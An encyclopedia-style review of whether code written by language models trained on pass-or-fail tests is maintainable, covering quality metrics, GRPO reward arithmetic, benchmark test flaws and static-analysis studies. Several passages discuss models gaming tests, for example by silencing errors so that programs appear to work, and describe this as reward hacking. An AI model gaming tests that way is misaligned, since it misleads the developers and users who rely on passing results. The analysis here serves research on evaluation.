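# Maintainability and engineering quality of code written by language models trained to pass tests

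## What code quality is and how coding models are trained and scored

Code quality refers to the properties of a program's source code that make it fit to use and to change. These include whether its output is correct, how easily a newcomer can read it, how fast it runs and how well it withstands attack. Code quality matters more now because large language models, systems that learn to produce text from vast collections of it, write a large share of new code, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). The companies that build these models train and score them largely by testing the programs the models write. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

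### The parts of software quality

The usual reference is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that defines terms for the quality of software products. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces the current edition, from 2023, unchanged. Kadam applies four of the standard's nine quality characteristics to source code, reasoning that researchers can rarely measure the others on a single function or repository.

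| Quality | Meaning in the standard | Usual measure for model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness (part of "functional suitability") | The product gives its intended users accurate results | Tests |
| Maintainability | The intended maintainers can modify the product effectively and efficiently | Naming, structure, complexity, documentation |
| Performance efficiency | The product meets its time limits and uses resources sparingly | Running time and memory, against a reference solution |
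| Security | The product protects data and defends against attack | Known classes of vulnerability |

The standard divides maintainability into five parts. Modularity means that changing one component does not affect the others, and reusability means that a component can be used in more than one system. Analysability is how easy it is to find the cause of a fault or predict the effects of a change. Modifiability is how easy it is to change the product without adding defects, and testability is how easy it is to check whether the product meets a requirement.

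The standard also lists whom each characteristic affects. Eight of the nine significantly influence the people who use the product, while maintainability affects only those who maintain it. This matters for any method that relies on tests, because a test, like a user, can only run the program and observe the result. An engineer can write a test for speed or for a known attack, but no input will show whether someone new to the code could understand it.

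Research on LLM-generated code has not followed the priorities of working engineers. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 papers and found that security and efficiency received most of the attention, but practitioners in the study's two workshops put maintainability and readability first. The workshops had only 15 participants, three of whom co-wrote the study, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The finding about the literature does not depend on them.

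### Measures taken from the source

Maintainability can be fully judged only when someone tries to change the code, perhaps years later. Researchers therefore often look for signs of it in the source code using static analysis, in which a tool checks the code without running it. Many of these tools look for code smells, patterns that work but tend to make later changes harder, such as a very long function. Another common target is duplication, where the same or nearly the same code appears in several places, so whoever corrects one copy has to find and correct the rest. Engineers use the term technical debt for the extra work that a quick or poor design choice adds to each later change.

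Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly the number of decision points plus one. The following Python function adds up delivery charges for a list of parcel weights.

```python
def delivery_cost(weights, express):
    total = 0
    for w in weights:
        if w > 20 and express:
            total += 25
        elif w > 20:
            total += 15
        else:
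            total += 5
    return total
```

Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of a measuring tool for Python, gives the counting rules. The `for`, the `if`, the `and` in its condition and the `elif` each add one. The `else` adds nothing, because the decision has already happened at the `if`. Four decisions plus one make a complexity of 5. If a programmer moves the three-way choice into a helper function, the outputs stay the same, but the helper has a complexity of 4 and the original function drops to 2. The average per function falls from 5 to 3, while the total rises from 5 to 6. Two studies of the same code can therefore disagree because one reports averages and the other totals.

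The Maintainability Index tries to compress several such measures into one number. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced it in 1992, after fitting a formula to engineers' ratings of systems at Hewlett-Packard. The version in Microsoft's Visual Studio runs from 0 to 100, with higher values meaning easier maintenance:

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171)

Here G is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is the Halstead volume, which is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Before the final scaling, doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2 points, about as much as adding 49 decision points does. As van Deursen argued in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (2014), the index is weak because all its inputs track the size of the code, so a developer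 would learn about as much from a plain line count.

### Training and grading by tests

A coding model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection that includes public source code, and it picks up human programmers' good and bad habits. Developers can then train it further on worked examples. For instance, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained two small models to reproduce about 10,000 code changes made by people.

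Training on tests is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives the model a task, and the model writes one or more programs. Software runs each program against hidden tests, which the model does not see while writing. Each program earns a test-based reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it does not. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make output like the programs that earned a 1 more likely, and the cycle repeats over many tasks. For a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps, the reward typically comes at the end and covers the whole sequence. The reward depends only on the test results, so neither a human solution nor the look of the code affects it.

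Some developers give partial credit when a model's code passes only some of the tests. *ProgramBench Vetted*, from the company Vetto, recommends training on tasks with many separate checks, because the share of checks passed is more informative than a single pass or fail. It still counts a task as resolved only when every test passes. The same kind of test suite is therefore used for both training and evaluation.

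When evaluating a model, the developer reports its pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's program passes all the grading tests. The model does not learn during evaluation. Two benchmarks appear throughout the research on code quality.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 programming contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The problems are dated so that a model can be tested using only those newer than its training data. Each program is graded with about 17 tests. Where a site kept its tests secret, the researchers had a language model write generators for the inputs.

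SWE-bench Verified consists of issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues paired each issue with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers, who decide what enters the repository, can accept (merge) or send back. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) then presented a 500-task subset that human reviewers had checked.

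For each task, the model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. Its change must pass the tests that failed before that fix and passed after it, as well as regression tests, which passed both before and after. The median task in the original SWE-bench has 51 regression tests. They check that a change doesn't break what already works, which is one of the things maintainers care about.

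Neither benchmark tests design much. Jain and colleagues excluded problems that require building a data structure or that accept several correct answers, because these cannot be graded by comparing outputs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that about 90% of that benchmark's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In the quickest group, which makes up 39% of the tasks, the human fix changed five lines on average. Only 4% of the tasks were refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does. A model with poor judgement about structure could therefore lose very few points on these tasks.

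### Where hidden tests go wrong

Hidden tests check a program's behaviour in selected cases. On a contest problem, they compare its outputs with the expected ones for a handful of inputs. On a repository task, they call particular functions and check their return values. They can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one, and both errors are common enough to matter.

Wrong solutions can pass when the tests cover too little. Jain and colleagues note that when other researchers added tests to HumanEval, an older benchmark of short functions, performance sometimes dropped by as much as 8%. SWE-bench Verified has a similar gap. Brand and Denain point out that it runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request changed. Researchers who ran the projects' whole test suites found patches that passed the benchmark but broke something elsewhere in the project.

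Correct solutions fail when the tests depend on something the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In one task from the static analysis tool Pylint, the goal is to show Python's type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the first check runs. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. It calls tests wide when they check extra behaviour that the task doesn't describe. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug, but the tests cover all three that the original pull request fixed.

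OpenAI found these cases in an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%: narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8% and other problems in 5.1%. These percentages apply only to a subset chosen for its difficulty, but the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the full benchmark of 500 even if the other 362 had no flaws. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had put the error rate at 5 to 10% after examining 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed. OpenAI's larger review suggests that estimate was too low, and Epoch AI, the research institute that published it, now labels its page on the benchmark "Flawed".

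Scores still kept climbing, and by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97%, as Kadam reports. If that system attempted all 500 tasks, it failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. Some of those passes may be good guesses about what a maintainer would do. The other explanation is memorization, and OpenAI had direct evidence of it. Every frontier model in its audit could reproduce the human fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks. This is called contamination, meaning that the benchmark tasks were in the training data. It affects measurements of code quality as well as capability, because a model that reproduces a maintainer's patch from memory also reproduces the maintainer's style, and an analyst who then measures the patch is partly measuring human work.

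In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which covered the 731 public tasks in Pro. An automated pipeline judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation in July. The audit counted both tests that reject correct work and tests that let incomplete work pass. The second kind, which can inflate a model's score, was the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the engineers.

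Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks. Benchmark errors affect any study of the quality of programs that pass. The sample includes some incomplete programs, which may look short and simple, and excludes some well-designed ones that failed because of a function name. Without the labels, researchers cannot remove the bad tasks and check whether their results still hold.

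### Two questions about passing code

Among programs that pass, how good is the code? And did training on tests make it so?

Researchers can study the first question using only a model's output. They collect programs that pass the tests, then assess them with a static analyser, an attack, a reviewer or a later change request. Some benchmarks now include such judgements in the score. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes on criteria for whether a maintainer could merge them, and a change that misses an essential criterion scores zero. The best result at its launch in October was 45.5%, from Claude Opus 5.5. Its tasks are also larger and harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between 45.5% and 97% is not a measure of poor quality.

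The second question, about cause, requires comparing the same model before and after training on tests, or two copies that differ only in what earned them a reward. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, and most studies instead examine a finished commercial model. That model's habits may come from the public code it first learned from, worked examples, training on human ratings, the tests, or the instructions in the prompt. For example, Kadam identifies two mechanisms that might contribute to long-winded code: the tendency of training on human ratings to favour longer answers, and a bias towards length in an algorithm used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Neither had been studied directly for its effect on code quality, so measuring bloated output cannot yet show whether either mechanism causes it.

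## Why a pass-or-fail reward cannot tell good code from bad

Hidden tests give each program a reward of 1 or 0, and a training algorithm uses these rewards to update the model. The arithmetic of the update shows where information about code quality is lost and what determines the code's style instead.

### From test results to updates

This reward, R, is either 1 or 0. When a coding agent works on a repository, the tests evaluate only the repository's final state (Qwen Team, 2026, *The Verification Horizon*), so the steps the agent took to get there do not affect R.

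A common way to use these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. For each task the model writes a group of programs, and GRPO gives each one an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

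If four programs in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failing one gets −1. A clean 12-line program that passes gets the same +1 as a passing program that runs to 60 lines because it contains the same block five times. A well-designed program that fails because of one small slip gets −1, the same as nonsense. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the formula for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives ±0.94, but the passing programs still tie.

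Clean and messy programs that pass in the same group always get equal reinforcement, but the amount depends on how many programs pass. If a share p of the group passes, each passing program gets √((1 − p)/p). This is +2.65 when one program in eight passes and +0.38 when seven do. A messy program that is the only one of eight to solve a hard task therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as a clean program on an easy task that seven of eight solve.

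GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token, or small piece of text, in a program, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains. A useless helper function in a passing program gets the same +1 as the line that solves the problem.

If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Yet such a group would be ideal for learning about quality, because it contains eight working solutions to one task that differ only in how the model wrote them. These groups become more common as models improve. All eight programs pass in 0.4% of groups when the model's pass rate on a task is 50%, and in 66% of groups when it is 95%.

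### The pull of starting habits

GRPO trains a model on its own output, so the result depends heavily on the model's habits from earlier training. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) report in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues, for example, found phrases such as "wait" in the output of the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Many people had credited reinforcement learning with teaching R1-Zero to stop and check itself with these phrases.

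Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows how a small lead can grow. In its model, an AI system chooses among a few actions, and each update to an action's score is proportional to the action's advantage times its current probability. Suppose a coding model writes passing programs with pasted blocks 30% of the time, clean passing programs 10% of the time, and failing programs otherwise. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4, so both passing styles have an advantage of 0.6. The update is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the pasted style and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the clean one. The pasted style's three-to-one lead therefore widens, and Geodesic proves that it continues to do so under continuous training. If two styles start level and the groups of samples are small, luck in the first few samples can decide which style becomes dominant.

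Some developers add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

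new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(R/β)

All passing programs have the same R, so the formula multiplies them all by the same factor. With β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, and the model in the example would write 62% pasted, 21% clean and 17% failing programs. Its pass rate would rise from 40% to 83%, but the ratio of pasted to clean would still be three to one.

Many developers now leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty guards against a learned reward model becoming inaccurate as outputs change, which is no concern when a fixed rule checks the answer. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration. But a model can stay close to its starting point without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models trained with GRPO on a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty to models trained on worked examples. At equal accuracy on the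 new task, the GRPO models had moved less from their starting point. The researchers also show, in a simplified setting, that this kind of training converges to the successful policy nearest to the original.

That result implies that the mix of passing styles stays roughly the same, whereas Geodesic's model implies that the more common style becomes even more common. We can't tell which is right for code, because Shenfeld and colleagues used mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot arm, and Geodesic presents its model as an aid to intuition. Neither account predicts that clean programs will catch up if they start as a minority.

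A pass-or-fail reward is even less likely to reinforce a style that the model almost never produces. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to decide when to give up on a key that usually works and switch to a hammer. When agents rarely switched to begin with, training cut the probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. In one run, however, the agent never tried the hammer under a particular rule, and the probability of switching under that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because learning carried over from other rules. Good coding habits might spread between tasks in the same way, if some tasks rewarded them.

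### The length bias in GRPO

The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by the response's length, and Liu and colleagues showed that this creates a bias. Suppose the 12-line program takes 150 tokens and the 60-line program takes 750. Both have an advantage of +1, but each token of the short program gets five times the weight, so training favours shorter correct responses. Among incorrect responses, it favours longer ones, because they receive a smaller penalty per token.

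The bias is therefore a poor explanation for bloated code that passes its tests, because it favours shorter programs among those that pass. It also acts on the whole response, including any reasoning before the program. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the bias shortens responses overall when most are right and lengthens them when most are wrong. According to the paper, the effect is small in GRPO and larger in GSPO, a related algorithm.

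To test a correction to GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once without its divisions by length and standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward levelled off. The corrected version prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all the tokens in a group, which gives each token equal weight.

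Any effect on the reasoning would also have to carry over to the code. Kadam reviewed 628 studies up to October 2026 and found no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning yields verbose code.

### When a style goes with passing

So far the competing styles have passed equally often. Now suppose a model writes half its programs in a clean style and half in a defensive one, with extra checks and fallback values for inputs that may never occur. On a given task, the clean programs pass 50% of the time and the defensive ones 60%, because a fallback sometimes handles a tested case that would otherwise fail.

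The overall pass rate is 55%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.50. In a large group, the average advantage is therefore (0.60 − 0.55)/0.50 = +0.10 for defensive programs and −0.10 for clean ones. Training makes clean programs less likely even though half of them pass and the reward contains no term for style. If each round of training reweighted the programs according to whether they passed, the defensive share would rise from 50% to 0.30/0.55 = 54.5% after one round. After ten rounds at the same pass rates, it would reach 86%.

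Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule, which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, it is:

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s scores how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. In the example the covariance is 0.045, which is the rise from 50% to 54.5%. Training makes a trait more common if it appears more often in programs that pass than in those that fail, even if it doesn't help them pass.

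In their experiment, they trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. At 25%, the suggestions carried no information, because a random guess among four options is right just as often. The equation estimated the final change to within 0.033 of the measured value.

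The equation explains changes from one checkpoint to the next but does not predict them. If the model in the example learned to write clean programs that also passed 60% of the time, the push towards defensive code would stop. Researchers also cannot derive the sign of the correlation for real code from theory. They would have to measure it by comparing styles within the same task, as GRPO does. A comparison across tasks would be misleading, because hard problems tend to produce both longer programs and more failures.

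### Three claims about quality

Critics of test-based training often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

| Claim | What happens in training | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is unrewarded | Passing programs earn the same reward whatever their design | Design follows the starting model's habits while the pass rate rises, and can differ between models and runs |
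| Quality is penalised | On the same task, badly designed programs pass more often than well-designed ones | Quality falls during training, and in the same direction in separate runs |
| The test is gamed | Programs pass without doing what the task asks | Programs fail new tests of the requested behaviour, and better-guarded tests reduce the problem |

By definition, a pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for qualities that the tests do not check. Whether it also penalises quality is an empirical question, and bad style in a finished model is not enough to show that it does. Audits have also found agents gaming the tests, but that is a failure of the tests themselves. Soubki and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which includes test gaming and other ways of exploiting a flawed reward, from the spread of unrewarded traits, because a trait can spread even when the reward is correct.

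The remedies differ too. More thorough tests would catch a program that returns the expected answers for a few known inputs, but not a correct program with one block pasted in five places. Error suppression, which means catching or silencing a failure so that the program appears to work, can fall under either of the last two claims. A catch-all handler that returns zero is gaming if the task asked for a proper error message. If the task didn't say how to handle errors, the handler is a poor habit that may happen to appear in code that passes.

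### Effort and the measured task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem with wages, where an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one the employer cannot. The worker bears a cost C(t₁, t₂) and earns α for each unit of measured output. The worker also does some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, because up to a point people like to work. Differentiating the conditions for the worker's best choice gives the effect of a higher α on the unmeasured task:

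∂t₂/∂α = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The subscripts denote second derivatives of the cost, and the denominator is positive. The effect on unmeasured effort therefore depends on the sign of C₁₂, which is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, paying more for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If it is zero, unmeasured effort doesn't change. If it is negative, effort on one task makes additional effort on the other less costly, so paying more for the measured task increases effort on both.

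The unpaid effort corresponds to the habits a model brings from pretraining. A C₁₂ of zero corresponds to quality that is unrewarded, and a positive C₁₂ to quality that is penalised. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who manipulates the performance measure, much as a model games tests.

The paper's best-known result is that a flat wage can work better than any incentive pay when workers can shift effort freely between tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Model developers can hardly follow this advice, since dropping the test reward would also lose the gain in pass rate. They can make more use of the paper's remark that factory employers who pay by the piece often inspect quality carefully as well.

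Because a language model does not dislike work, something else has to make the tasks compete. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume a fixed budget of computation and prove that a system which responds to its evaluation will put less than the ideal effort into qualities the evaluation leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, also assume limited resources and identify conditions under which endless pursuit of an incomplete reward drives overall value arbitrarily low. Both results depend on scarcity, and it is unclear how well that assumption fits code. A 12-line program uses fewer tokens than a 60-line one, so good design can save part of the budget, though finding that design may take more reasoning.

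### Preference training

Models are seldom trained on tests alone, and training on human ratings could favour readable code. The Qwen Team also describes rewards based on written rubrics for web pages, feedback from users, and an automated agent that inspects a whole codebase. For models trained in these ways, the argument about pass-or-fail rewards applies to only one stage of training, so it cannot predict the style of the finished model's code.

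The objection is weaker when test-based training is the final or only stage. Mellum 2's training, for example, ended with automatically checkable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose these over human feedback because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, while a learned reward model would have added noise. Preference training also helps only if the people or models rating the code look at its design. Reading the explanation and running the program once reveals little more about design than a test does.

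### Long tasks and short episodes

A stronger objection is that good structure might help an agent pass. An agent that works on a program for hours has to reread and change its own code, so confusing code should make it fail more often. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, C₁₂ would be negative. Kadam's tests of thirteen current models fit this idea, since maintainability rose with capability. But the stronger models probably differ from the weaker ones in many ways besides their experience of long tasks, including the code they first learned from.

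Whether good structure increases the reward depends on when the episode ends. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the request to the reward. In a typical repository task, the agent starts with code that other people have kept in order, makes one change and receives its reward. A bad design creates extra work for whoever makes the next change, but that happens after the episode ends and so doesn't affect the reward.

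Suppose one program implements a pricing rule in five places and another implements it in one. Both pass the current tests, so both earn a reward of 1 if the episode ends there. Now suppose the episode continues with a second request that changes the rule, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of finding and correcting each copy. It has a 95% chance of updating the single copy, but only a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of updating all five. The same pass-or-fail reward then favours the cleaner design without a separate measure of quality.

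Reinforcement learning allows longer episodes, so a developer can string several requests together and test the code after each one. Some researchers have begun to change the reward along these lines. The reward is still a weak signal about individual design choices, because GRPO assigns the same advantage to everything the agent did in an episode. If a choice only slightly improves the odds of passing, it takes many groups of attempts to distinguish its effect from chance.

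Longer episodes also reward good code organization only to the extent that it helps the agent itself. If the agent had a 99% chance of finding each of five copies of the same code, it would correct all five 95% of the time, only four percentage points less often than if there were a single copy. A person who searches less thoroughly might miss far more copies, and the reward would not reflect that difference.

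## Static analysis of programs that pass benchmark tests

Running a benchmark produces a large collection of programs already marked right or wrong. Running static analysers on these programs is the easiest way to look for differences in quality that the pass rate does not show, because it requires no new tests or human reviewers. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) did this for 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems.

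### Profiling 73 models on LiveCodeBench

The benchmark's public archive now covers up to 1,055 problems, with ten programs from each model for each problem. Huang and colleagues ran three tools on the first of each ten. Pylint checks Python code against a long list of rules and sorts its findings into conventions (style), refactoring (needlessly complicated structure), warnings (questionable usage) and errors (mistakes likely to cause a crash). Radon measures length, cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index. SonarQube counts maintainability, reliability and security issues. They found almost no security issues because contest programs rarely open files, run shell commands or query databases, so researchers need other tasks to study security.

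The researchers analysed an all-code sample, which contains every program the models wrote, and a correct-only sample, which contains just the programs that passed the tests. A failed program may look short and simple because it is unfinished, and the correct-only sample avoids this problem. However, weak models solve few hard problems, so their correct-only averages for hard tasks are based on few programs.

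Longer programs also give an analyser more to complain about. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a density for each model at each level of difficulty:

findings per 100 lines = 100 × total findings / total source lines

Source lines leave out comments and blank lines. Correct programs by Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Qwen3-235B, correct programs only | Easy | Medium | Hard |
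|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines per program | 11.36 | 25.54 | 41.05 |
| Pylint findings per program | 5.19 | 10.24 | 13.87 |
| Pylint findings per 100 lines | 45.68 | 40.08 | 33.78 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues per program | 0.63 | 1.49 | 2.38 |
| SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines | 5.55 | 5.83 | 5.80 |

From easy to hard tasks, Pylint findings per program rise 2.7 times, but the programs grow 3.6 times longer, so the density of findings falls by about a quarter. The 14 findings in a solution matter to someone who has to clean it up, but comparing the model's habits on easy and hard tasks requires the density. Density still partly reflects length, because some Pylint rules, such as the one requiring a description at the top of a file, can produce only one finding per file, which adds less to the density of a longer program. The density of SonarQube findings hardly changes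 between difficulty levels, so there is little sign here that the model writes worse code per line on harder problems.

Some differences between models remain after the adjustment. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B has between 127 and 131 Pylint findings per 100 lines at every level, while most of the other models in the paper's tables have between 27 and 58. Most of Nemotron's findings are warnings, nearly one per line, which suggests that they come from a single formatting rule, such as the one on indentation. If so, an automatic formatter would fix them.

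Which model appears to write cleaner code can also depend on the tool. The paper gives detailed figures for the model with the highest pass rate from each of ten organisations. On hard tasks, correct programs by Claude Opus 4 have the lowest density of SonarQube maintainability issues of the ten (3.13 per 100 lines) but the second-highest density of Pylint findings (45.31). Mistral-Large has the highest SonarQube density (8.57) but a lower Pylint density than most of the others.

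### Whether better models write cleaner code

Huang and colleagues report that models with higher pass rates tend to write longer and more complex programs with more comments. These programs also have more static analysis findings about conventions and refactoring, but fewer errors. Among individual programs, however, those that pass have a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than those that fail, even though they are also longer on average.

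Both can be true, because one result compares models and the other compares programs. However, the advantage of passing programs is less certain than it appears. They are longer, which lowers the Maintainability Index, so something else must be raising their scores. This may be comments, which are more common in passing programs. Radon's version of the index takes the formula used in Visual Studio and adds a bonus for comments, worth up to 29 of the 100 points. On hard tasks, correct programs by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about equally long, at 42 and 39 source lines. DeepSeek's contain almost no comments and score 41, while Gemini's average 17 lines of comments and score 67. The bonus alone could account for this 26-point gap. Comments can help a reader, but the index counts them regardless of what they explain.

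The mix of tasks may also matter. For all ten models, the index for correct programs is 13 to 25 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. Models also solve easy tasks more often, so correct programs include a larger share of easy tasks, on which almost any solution scores well. On hard tasks alone, nine of the ten models have a lower average index for their correct programs than for all their programs, the reverse of the overall result.

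That reversal is only weak evidence, because the two sets of averages are hard to reconcile. For example, Kimi-k1.6's programs for easy problems have almost the same average length in both samples (10.2 and 10.1 source lines), but their average complexity is 8.9 in the all-code sample and 4.0 in the correct-only one. Removing a few failed programs could hardly cause such a drop. A better test would compare passing and failing programs that the same model wrote for the same problem, which the archive would allow because it contains ten attempts at each problem.

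The researchers repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, the older benchmark of short functions, where correctness and cleanliness go together more closely. Code from models with higher pass rates has a higher Maintainability Index, fewer SonarQube maintainability issues and fewer Pylint findings, especially warnings and errors. The tendency of stronger models to write longer code is weaker on HumanEval, possibly because a function of a few lines leaves little room to expand. The link between pass rate and long, complex code therefore depends partly on the use of contest problems.

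The study shows that style can vary widely among capable models. Depending on the model, correct solutions to hard tasks average from zero to 17 lines of comments, and their Maintainability Index ranges from 40 to 76. This variation is consistent with the idea that tests don't reward style, but differences in preference training could also produce it. The study did not measure any model before and after training on tests, so it can't show what that training does to a model.

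### The Sonar study of Java programs

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) comes from Sonar, which makes SonarQube, and recommends static analysis as a safeguard. Sonar's researchers gave five models 4,442 Java tasks and checked the answers with SonarQube, using about 550 rules. The tasks came from ComplexCodeEval and from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short exercises. The researchers ran tests only on the answers to the HumanEval and MBPP tasks.

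| Model | Tests passed | Issues | Lines of code | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 7,225 | 370,816 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 6,576 | 288,126 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 5,476 | 209,994 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 5,159 | 196,927 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 3,903 | 120,288 | 32.4 |

The study's main conclusion is that a model's pass rate has no direct correlation with the number of issues in its passing solutions. For the programs as a whole, however, the table shows that a higher pass rate always came with more issues in total but fewer per 1,000 lines. With only five models this could be chance, but it matches the pattern on LiveCodeBench, where stronger models write more code and so have more findings.

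For passing solutions, the study uses issues per passing task, which is 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.45 for OpenCoder-8B. This is the total number of issues in a model's code divided by the estimated number of tasks it passed: for Claude Sonnet 4, 7,225 / (4,442 × 0.7704) = 2.11. The total includes issues in failed programs and in the ComplexCodeEval answers, which nobody tested. If a model failed more tests, its figure would rise even if its passing code stayed the same, so the figure cannot show whether passing programs from better models are cleaner.

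For every model, between 90% and 93% of the issues were code smells, 5% to 8% were bugs and about 2% were security vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 had 6,661 smells and 423 bugs, and OpenCoder-8B had 3,589 smells and 247 bugs. The models also differed in the kinds of smell they produced. Dead, unused or redundant code made up 43% of OpenCoder's smells and 15% of Sonnet 4's. That is about 1,530 cases for OpenCoder and 990 for Sonnet 4, although Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code. Sonnet 4 had far more findings about design and framework conventions, roughly 1,480 compared with OpenCoder's 450.

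One comparison of successive Anthropic models suggests that a model can pass more tests yet produce more severe bugs. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and its code had a lower density of issues. But the number of bugs that SonarQube rates as blockers, its most severe level, rose from about 25 of 352 (7.1%) to about 58 of 423 (13.7%). The newer model wrote 29% more code, which is far too little to explain the increase. However, these are small numbers from a single pair of models.

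### Model code against human code

Whether 14 findings in a program is a lot depends partly on how many a human-written program would have. Three groups of researchers have compared models with human programmers and reached different conclusions about which do better.

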